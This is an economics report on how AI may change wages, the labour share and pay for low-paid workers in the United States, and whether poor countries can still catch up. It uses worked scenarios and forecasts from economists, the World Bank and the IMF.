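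Workers do worst when AI replaces many of them without saving employers much. Korinek and colleagues combine the AI from the substantial scenario with scarce capital, almost complete automation and no new human tasks. GDP is then 7.2% higher than without AI, but total labour income falls by the equivalent of 4.3% of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would use up 84% of the economy's gain.

Pay in cognitive jobs also adjusts slowly. In the extreme scenario, if it adjusted at once, cognitive pay would be 42% lower than without AI, pay in other jobs would be 70% higher, and total unemployment would be 3.1%. If cognitive pay hardly adjusted, cognitive workers who kept their jobs would earn slightly more than without AI, but total unemployment would be 15.2%.

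### What this would mean for low-paid workers

These results are mixed for the poor. Cleaners, cooks, care assistants and farm workers are all in the group whose pay rises by a third. But many low-paid people work in shops and offices, and Korinek and colleagues count cashiers, shop assistants and receptionists as cognitive workers. Suppose a cleaner and a cashier would each earn $2,500 a month in 2030 without AI. In the extreme scenario, the cleaner earns $3,340 and the cashier, if still employed, earns $2,210.

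Most of the cleaner's gain comes from the difficulty of changing occupations. If everyone could move freely between the two groups, the model's equations imply that all workers would earn the same wage, only about 7% higher than without AI, or about $2,675 for the cleaner. So a policy that helped cashiers become cleaners would reduce unemployment but also take away much of the cleaners' raise.

The lowest-paid manual workers would probably face the most competition. Anthropic suggests that programmers and call-centre agents might become electricians or nurses, but both jobs take years of training, and the technical paper counts nurses as cognitive workers. Cleaning, warehouse work and food preparation are much easier to enter. Among unemployed Americans who found work, 28% of former sales and office workers took a job outside the cognitive group, compared with 10% of former managers and professionals.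 If displaced clerks go mostly into low-paid jobs, electricians could get more than the average raise for manual workers, and cleaners could get much less.

The model also leaves out several things that matter to low-paid workers. It has no robots, so AI never cleans a hotel room or drives a lorry. This is the main reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. The model also omits the fall in spending when people lose their jobs. An unemployed accountant eats out less, which hurts cooks and waiters. Within each group, everyone earns the same wage, so the model can't show whether a cashier loses more than a lawyer.

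Other omissions could make the results too pessimistic. The model leaves out policy responses and the value of the AI that people use at home. It also leaves out productivity gains in work that machines already did before 2024, which could help sustain the labour share. Some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Others thought the extreme scenario was only a thought experiment, or that the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

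### How far the labour share can fall before workers lose

In the extreme scenario, total labour income stays the same because faster growth makes up for a smaller share. Tabarrok worked out the general rule in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. Labour income is GDP multiplied by the labour share, so workers as a group break even when

labour share with AI = labour share without AI × [(1 + growth without AI) ÷ (1 + growth with AI)]^years.

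Suppose that without AI the economy would grow by 2% a year and workers would get 60% of it. After ten years, the break-even points are:

| Yearly growth with AI | Size of the economy compared with no AI | Break-even labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% larger | 54% |
| 5% | 34% larger | 45% |
| 10% | 113% larger | 28% |
| 15% | 232% larger | 18% |

Tabarrok applies the rule to three views of AI. A pessimist who thinks AI will replace some workers without adding much output might expect 2.1% growth and a labour share of 56.6%. Workers would need a transfer of 2.7% of GDP to break even. If an optimist's forecast of 4.1% growth and a labour share of 51.4% proved right, workers would come out ahead without any transfer. If AI displaced three quarters of labour income but growth reached 10%, the labour share would fall to 22.9% and workers would need a transfer of 5.3% of GDP to break even.

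Tabarrok also extended Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios to ten years and found that workers as a group needed a transfer only in the modest scenario. Weak AI can therefore be worse for workers' total income than powerful AI. But the rule doesn't show that fast growth will happen. American GDP grew by 4.7% in the best year of the 1990s internet boom, and the 5% row requires faster growth than that every year for a decade.

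The ten-year totals also don't show how workers fare in the years between. Suppose growth is 5% and the labour share drops to 45% within three years instead of ten. After three years, workers as a group earn 18% less than they would have without AI, and about 13% less than when they started. They don't catch up with the no-AI path until the tenth year, and families with no savings can't borrow against that recovery in the meantime.

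The totals also don't show how workers fare relative to capital owners. With 10% growth and a labour share of 28%, workers break even, but the income of capital owners is nearly four times what it would have been. Like the average wage, the totals can hide clerks' losses behind electricians' gains.

### Whether a smaller share can mean higher pay

In the break-even calculation, growth and the labour share are separate assumptions. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that they are connected, because the same automation that lowers the labour share also raises output. Suppose an hour of work produces $100 and the worker gets 60% of it. If the share falls to 59.4% and output stays the same, pay falls from $60 to $59.40. But if output also rises to $103.40 because machines have taken over some tasks, the worker gets $61.42, a 2.4% raise.

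They estimate that pay in the United States rises 2.4% when the labour share falls by 1% of its level. They prove that in a competitive economy, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Using data from the United States and 11 other rich countries, they conclude that the labour share is above that level in all of them. They also estimate that the falling labour share produced about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

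Pay can indeed rise when workers get a smaller share of a bigger total, but the estimate is less reliable. The gain in output in the formula depends on the logarithm of capital per hour of work. American workers have a few hundred dollars of capital for each hour they work in a year, and the logarithm of a few hundred is more than 5. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, its logarithm is negative, and the formula can give a loss instead of a gain. Choosing a unit amounts to assuming how good machines are at the tasks they take over, which is the main thing the calculation should determine.

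Autor and Kausik also warn that their result fails if the labour share falls because companies have more market power. Wages would then fall too, with no gain in output to make up for the loss. Recent profits are a reason for concern: profit per unit of output at American non-financial corporations rose by 18.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while labour cost per unit fell by 0.8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The rise in profit could reflect market power, a temporary reward for investing early or an ordinary boom.

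Autor and Kausik expect inequality to widen even if they are right about average pay, because ownership of capital is so uneven. They point to Norway, which invests its oil money in a public fund, as an example of how a country can share income from capital.

### Whether data centres take investment from other employers

The economist Paul Krugman expects the AI boom to push wages down by reducing overall demand for workers. He argues that money spent on data centres would otherwise have paid for factories, homes and equipment that need many more workers. In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, Krugman (2026) cites an estimate that a typical 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion. Once running, it employs only 50 to 150 people. The average American worker uses about $700,000 of buildings and equipment, so the same money would support more than 10,000 jobs elsewhere.

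Krugman also cites a forecast that the largest technology companies will spend over $10 trillion on data centres by 2032. He estimates that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it would have if invested elsewhere. He expects employers to compete less for workers and wages to fall until those people find other jobs, rather than unemployment to rise by ten million.

The textbook formula behind the 17% wage gain gives a rough estimate of the effect. About 166 million Americans have jobs, so at $700,000 each they use about $116 trillion of capital. Taking away $10 trillion would leave them with about 9% less and lower wages by around 3.5%. This is close to an upper limit, because AI chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so the full $10 trillion would never be in use at once. The estimate also assumes that the data centres don't make other workers more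 productive.

The argument needs evidence that AI investment replaces other investment. *AI Versus Everything Else* (Krugman, 2026) explains that when the economy is near full employment, a surge in borrowing pushes up interest rates, and companies and home buyers cut back. AI companies keep spending because interest rates matter less for chips, which lose their value quickly. Since the start of 2023, American investment in information technology and software has risen as a share of GDP, while all other investment has fallen. Other investment did not fall in the technology boom of the 1990s, largely because foreign investors supplied much of the money.

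The timing fits, but other investment may have fallen for unrelated reasons, such as lower demand for offices since the pandemic. The argument would also be weaker if the job market weakened because, as Krugman notes, extra spending tends to encourage other investment when many people are out of work.

His argument also casts doubt on the average wages in the scenarios. Korinek and colleagues assumed a fairly generous supply of capital, partly because companies can finance computing equipment on a world market. Krugman sees no sign of a surge of foreign money in the balance of payments. If he is right, the first row of the capital table, where the average wage falls in both scenarios, may be more realistic than their main assumption.

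### Whether people will keep paying for human work

In the longer run, wages depend on whether buyers still want people to do things that machines could do. Thompson expects that they will. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for Forethought, Trammell starts by showing how strong the case for human work can be.

Suppose people's satisfaction is 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L is the quantity of human services, such as live concerts. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1, so people could live well without the human services. But the quantity of human work can hardly grow, because there is at most one worker per person. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect how much people value one more unit of each good, spending divides like this:

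| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Once people have nearly all the machine-made goods they want, they would spend almost all their additional money on human labor if it were the only thing still scarce. Trammell doubts that this will happen, because land and patented products are also scarce and could take a growing share of spending. So could contests such as lawsuits and wars, where each side wants more than its opponent however much both already have. Some people may also never run out of uses for machines, for example if machines could extend their lives.

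Time also limits demand for services provided by people. A concert takes up an evening, and if machines offered much better ways to spend it, people might turn down the concert even if it were free. Trammell gives the example of driverless taxis, which many passengers already prefer to taxis with drivers. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of American GDP, and pay in that sector is less than 0.6% of GDP.

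Trammell concludes that the labour share will probably fall towards zero eventually, but does not predict the same for wages. Workers could earn more than they do today as long as machines were better at some tasks than at others, since people could specialise in the rest. A few famous performers could also keep the labour share up while everyone else's pay shrank relative to the economy. Care work is probably the better prospect for low-paid people, since many parents and patients may still want a person even after machines can do the job. But the essay is about the distant future. Over the next few years, cleaners' and carers' pay depends much more on who else is looking for those jobs.

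### Jobs and pay at the end of 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The government also lowered its earlier job counts for September and October by 78,000. Unemployment was still only 4.0%, and average hourly pay was $38.10, up 3.0% over the year, according to official figures collected in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Consumer prices had risen about 3.5% in the year to the third quarter, though more slowly towards the end, so pay was at best roughly keeping up with prices. Wage growth has been slowing for some time, as Gould points out in *A weakening labor market* for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers.

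Workers' pay is rising more slowly than their output. Output per hour in American business outside farming rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter, while hourly pay and benefits rose by 0.7% after inflation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports. The labour share fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. On a Commerce Department measure, workers' pay and benefits were 49.6% of the country's income that quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which that figure is below half.

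These numbers are in the direction the scenarios predict, but they are weak evidence about AI because the labour share had been falling for decades before chatbots. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that a collapse in the share is very unlikely. It points out that the share stayed mostly between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023, and that workers displaced by earlier technologies usually found new occupations. But by the foundation's measure, the share was 57% in 2023, at the bottom of that range.

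Korinek and colleagues think AI's effects on the job market have been fairly muted so far. Their scenarios hardly differ until after 2027, so economists can't tell from 2026 figures which one the country is in. The best early sign would be a gap between pay in manual and personal jobs and pay in cognitive jobs. Compared with where the two would have been without AI, manual and personal pay in 2030 is ahead of cognitive pay by less than 1% in the modest scenario, about 6% in the substantial one and about 50% in the extreme one. Average pay combines both groups and would hide the gap. To see whether low earners were gaining, economists would also need to separate them from high earners within each group, such as cleaners from electricians and cashiers from lawyers.

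## Whether poor countries can still catch up

For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, according to Trammell and Patel. Some economists expect AI to end this catch-up growth, and others think AI could speed it up.

Catch-up had stalled in many places before AI could have had much effect. Outside China and India, income per person in developing countries will not regain its pre-pandemic level relative to rich countries until after 2028, according to a World Bank projection reported in Newswav's *World Bank warns 2020s could become a 'lost decade'*. The pandemic and the wars in Ukraine and Iran hit the poorest countries especially hard. These countries now have heavy debts and little capacity to build the infrastructure and skills that AI requires, according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026).

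### How countries caught up

A rich country already uses the best equipment available, so it grows only as fast as people invent something better. A poor country can grow much faster by importing what others have invented. If a tailor makes $3 worth of clothes a day by hand and an imported sewing machine raises that to $12, output quadruples without any new invention. In a country where every tailor already has a machine, a better model might raise output by 2%.

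Exports made catching up possible on a large scale. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) describe how East Asian countries started with simple manufactured goods that needed a lot of cheap labour. Exporting them brought in jobs, tax revenue, foreign currency and experience, and the countries then moved on to more complex products. Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea to concentrate on growing rice, which it was relatively good at. It built up industry instead, because no country had become rich by growing rice.

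Imam and Temple (2026) conclude in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* that the ability to use new knowledge matters more than access to AI. They find that poor countries have narrowed the gaps in capital and schooling more readily than the gap in productivity. They estimate that a country in the least productive group takes about 65 years on average to leave it if its people's education and skills are below a certain threshold, and about 25 years if they are above it. If the chance of leaving is the same every year, about 27% of the less skilled countries would leave within 20 years, compared with 56% of the others. Education may not explain the whole difference, because skilled countries may also have better governments.

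### If machines replace the labour that poor countries sell

Suppose sewing a shirt takes half an hour. The labor costs $10 where workers earn $20 an hour and 50 cents where they earn $1, so clothing brands save money by having the shirt sewn in the poor country, even after paying 50 cents to ship it across the world. Then a company builds a robot that can sew the shirt near the customer for 80 cents. To match that price, workers in the poor country would have to accept 60 cents an hour instead of $1.

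Korinek and Stiglitz show how this could affect a whole country. In their model, world output is

Y = K^α × L^(1−α),

where K is capital, L is labour and α is capital's share of income. A worker earns (1 − α) × (K ÷ L)^α, and automation raises α. Suppose α rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and there are 3 units of capital per worker, measured so that the new technology is worth using above 1 unit. World output rises by 12%, but wages fall by 7%. A country that owns no capital and lives on selling labour-intensive goods gets 7% poorer while the world gets richer. With 10 units of capital per worker, wages would rise by 5%, because the extra output would more than make up for labour's smaller share.

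Within one country, the government could tax the winners and compensate the losers, but Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution does this between countries. In a country that exports clothes to pay for imported food, workers' pay could fall below what they need to live on. Oil exporters could suffer similarly if AI helped the rest of the world use less oil.

Trammell and Patel consider the extreme case in which machines can do all the work. A poor country would then no longer have underused labour that imported equipment could make productive, so countries' incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. If one country had 30 times as much capital per person as another and both reinvested at the same rate, it would still be 30 times as rich a century later. Countries with valuable natural resources might be a partial exception.

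The loss may not come soon, and it may not last. In Korinek and Stiglitz's own analysis, new investment can eventually leave workers better off, as in the textbook example, unless the owners of a scarce resource capture the gains. Even so, a poor country could be worse off for years.

The other reason is that AI in 2026 mostly does office work. If it halves the price of software and engineering advice, a country that sold 1,000 shirts to pay for those services would need to sell only 500. This gain is the opposite of the loss in the model. By this reasoning, garment exporters are more threatened by robots than by chatbots, and the countries most exposed to chatbots are those that sell office work.

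### The case for cheap expertise

The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) claims that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. This is more a slogan than a forecast, but there is an argument behind it. Generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in developing countries, compared with 14.2% in rich ones, and could make workers more productive in another 16.2%, close to the 18.7% in rich countries. AI could also be worth more where experts are scarce. A program that reads X-rays fairly well adds a great deal in a district with no radiologists but little in a hospital with ten.

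The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives several examples of tools that cost little to run. Nuru, a phone app that works offline, diagnosed diseased leaves more accurately than the advisers governments send to farmers. In a trial in 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers who used a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more and sought care more often. Cough Against TB, an Indian app, flagged nine in ten people who had tuberculosis from the sound of their cough, but that figure doesn't measure how many healthy people it flagged by mistake. Only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

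Poor countries don't have to train the most advanced models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. The smallest model that could match the first version of ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in 2022. By 2024 it had 3.8 billion, small enough to run on a phone. Developers in Latin America built Latam-GPT by adapting an open-weight model from Meta. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) cites two hopeful examples, the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built an advanced model cheaply, and the mobile payment service M-Pesa, which spread in Kenya without needing bank branches.

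But the supply of free models may not last. The share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020, according to the World Bank. Models also often fail in places unlike those they were trained for. One tool that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from the lighting in its training images.

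Rich countries can use the same cheap tools, so the tools narrow the gap only if poor countries gain more from them. Poor countries may gain more each time they use AI, but they use it much less.

### Forecasts of the gap

Cerutti and colleagues, who work at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimate how much larger each region's economy would be after ten years because of AI. They use a cautious and an optimistic assumption about how much AI raises productivity:

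| Region | Cautious | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies outside the EU and Switzerland | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Other emerging economies, mostly in Asia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |

The ranking of the regions follows largely from the assumptions. Cerutti and colleagues start from estimates of how much AI could raise productivity in Britain, and multiply them by two ratios to get each region's gain. One compares how many jobs AI can affect, and the other compares how well prepared the countries are, judged by their digital networks, skills, innovation and laws. A region with two thirds of America's exposed jobs and half its preparedness gets a third of America's productivity gain.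 If export restrictions or shortages halved the productivity gain in poorer countries other than China, their economies would be about one percentage point smaller than in the optimistic case. The American gain would then be more than three times that of low-income countries. Raising each country's preparedness to the best level in its group would narrow the gap but not close it.

These differences are small compared with ordinary catch-up growth. In the earlier example of a poor country growing by 5% a year and a rich one by 2%, the ratio of their incomes falls from 30 to 22.5 in ten years. With the optimistic AI gains for low-income countries and the United States included, the ratio falls only to 23.0, which sets the poor country back by about a year. But AI raises productivity everywhere in this model, so the model leaves out the danger Korinek and Stiglitz describe, in which a country's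 exports lose their value.

The World Bank reports a much larger effect in its most optimistic scenario, where AI raises sustainable annual growth from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing countries. Developing countries would grow faster than they would without AI, but they would catch up more slowly. If those rates lasted, the ratio of advanced economies' total output to developing countries' would take about 56 years to halve instead of 25. Income per person would converge even more slowly, because population grows faster in poor countries.

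About two thirds of the difference in productivity gains comes from wider use of AI in rich countries, so faster adoption elsewhere could close much of it. The Bank thinks that is unlikely. In its most likely scenario, the gap between rich and developing countries in the share of people using AI widens from 24 percentage points to 46 by 2035. These figures come from estimates of ChatGPT use, so they differ from Microsoft's.

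Companies in developing countries are more hopeful. In the Bank's survey, those in six developing countries expected AI to raise their output per worker by between 2% and 21% over three years, depending on how fast it develops, while American companies expected between 3% and 8%. But the survey covered only registered firms with at least five employees, and in the poorer developing countries nearly 90% of people work in businesses with fewer than ten.

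The United Nations Development Programme also warns that AI could reverse decades of convergence. In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) expect the gap to be temporary but possibly long-lasting. In their model, rich countries adopt AI first and gain immediately, while poorer ones adopt it later and face a higher cost of capital in the meantime. For example, if interest rates rise by one percentage point, a government that has to refinance $10 billion of debt pays an extra $100 million a year that it could have spent on power lines or schools.

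### What has happened to exports so far

India and the Philippines created many jobs by running call centres, processing data and doing office work for foreign companies. AI can already do some of this work, so these industries are an early test of Korinek and Stiglitz's argument.

The evidence is mixed. One large online freelancing platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. Freelancers are easier to drop than a call centre with a long contract, so other outsourced work may have fallen less. According to the World Bank, generative AI has cut monthly job listings in South Asia by about 20% in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace, and in India entry-level workers were hit hardest. Hiring slowed less at local firms without foreign customers, perhaps because they were slower to adopt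 AI. Other studies found that AI increased outsourcing by making workers abroad more productive, and some found no measurable effect.

AI could either reduce or preserve call-center jobs in the Philippines. Customer-support agents there became 15% more productive with an AI assistant, according to the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026). At that rate, a client with the same number of calls needs only 87 agents instead of 100. But if the lower cost leads clients to buy 15% more calls, all 100 keep their jobs. If AI starts answering most calls without an agent, the number of jobs will fall unless demand more than doubles.

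In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. Those figures predate chatbots, so they indicate how much Kenya could lose rather than any losses so far. Most people who lose such jobs are educated and far from the poorest, but poorer people depend on these workers' spending and taxes.

Other countries are earning money from the AI boom by making its hardware. Chips, electronics and other goods that go into AI systems grew from about 13% of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17% by the end of 2025. Developing countries, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, supplied about a third of the exports. In early 2026, growth in South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand beat the IMF's forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell slightly short, according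 to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026).

This looks like the old route to growth, in which factories made goods for richer customers, but it mostly helps countries that already had an electronics industry. Axios reports that the outlook worsened for low-income countries with less exposure to AI.

### Where the data centres are and who owns them

Developing countries had less than a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity in mid-2025, and low-income countries had less than 0.1%, according to the World Bank. These figures cover data centres of all kinds, and the most powerful AI chips are probably more concentrated.

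Ownership is concentrated too. Five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) were expected to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which is more than Argentina's annual output. Data centres made up more than a fifth of the money companies worldwide invested in new projects abroad in 2025. Rich countries received the most, but Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia were among the top ten recipients. A data centre in a developing country may therefore belong to a foreign company.

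The host country gets construction work, rent for the land, taxes and payments for electricity. A 200-megawatt data-centre campus running at full power would spend about $140 million a year on electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the power station burns imported gas, part of that money leaves the country. Once the campus is running, it provides few jobs. The chips come from abroad, and the profit goes to the foreign owner. Governments often offer tax breaks to attract data centres, which reduces what the country keeps.

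### What a country keeps when it buys AI

A country can gain from AI even when it pays foreign suppliers for it. If a Kenyan company pays a foreign supplier $100 for software that lets it produce $300 more, Kenya is $200 better off. But a country can lose when AI replaces local workers.

Suppose a company pays its clerks $120 for some paperwork, and a foreign supplier offers to do it with AI for $100. The company saves $20, the clerks lose $120, and the country as a whole loses $100 until the clerks find other work. This table shows how the result changes if competition cuts the price of AI to $10, or if the clerks find new work that pays $70:

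| Price paid abroad | Clerks find no work | Clerks find work paying $70 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 loss | $30 loss |
| $10 | $10 loss | $60 gain |

Athey and Scott Morton point out that a company choosing AI has no reason to consider its workers' losses or that its payments leave the country. They suggest that governments regulate suppliers' fees and help displaced workers find productive jobs, for example in health care or education. Suppliers can charge both for access and for each use, so if a government caps only one charge, the other will probably rise. A small country may also struggle to regulate a foreign company that could stop selling there.

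Local businesses can keep more of the money from AI in the country. If a Nigerian start-up sells farmers a $100 service and pays $40 of that to a foreign AI developer, $60 stays in Nigeria. If it runs an open-weight model instead, it pays no fee for the model but still needs computing power, much of which may come from a foreign data centre. The World Bank examined about 3,600 AI start-ups in developing countries and found that 72% adapted existing technology for other businesses, while fewer than 1% tried to build advanced models.

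### What would show who is right

The best early evidence will come from countries that sell office work abroad. If AI mainly helps their workers, India and the Philippines should earn more from service exports, and entry-level hiring should recover. If Korinek and Stiglitz are right, these countries will have to cut prices to keep customers, and total pay in the industry will fall even if it handles more work. Economists should therefore track prices and total pay as well as jobs.

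Where companies build their next clothing and electronics factories will help show whether poor countries can still catch up through manufacturing exports. If companies put highly automated plants near rich customers, and wages in exporting countries stagnate, that route is closing. Whether this happens depends on how soon AI can do physical work. The World Bank projects that AI could affect about 25% of jobs in developing countries by 2035 with moderate progress, and more than half if it can also do routine manual tasks.

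Economists could test whether cheap expertise helps by comparing districts that received AI tools for clinics, schools or farms with similar districts that did not. If the tools work, health, learning and harvests should improve faster where experts are scarcest. Even if the tools helped people greatly, a country could still fall further behind if richer countries gained more.

Growth figures will be harder to interpret, because wars, debt and the hardware boom also affect them. The most useful test would be whether income per person in poor countries, excluding the big hardware exporters, is growing faster than in rich ones by 2030. If it is not, economists should compare countries that sell many outsourced services with similar countries that sell few. If only the service exporters fell behind, lost exports would be the likely cause. If both groups did, slow adoption, expensive borrowing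 or older problems would be more likely.
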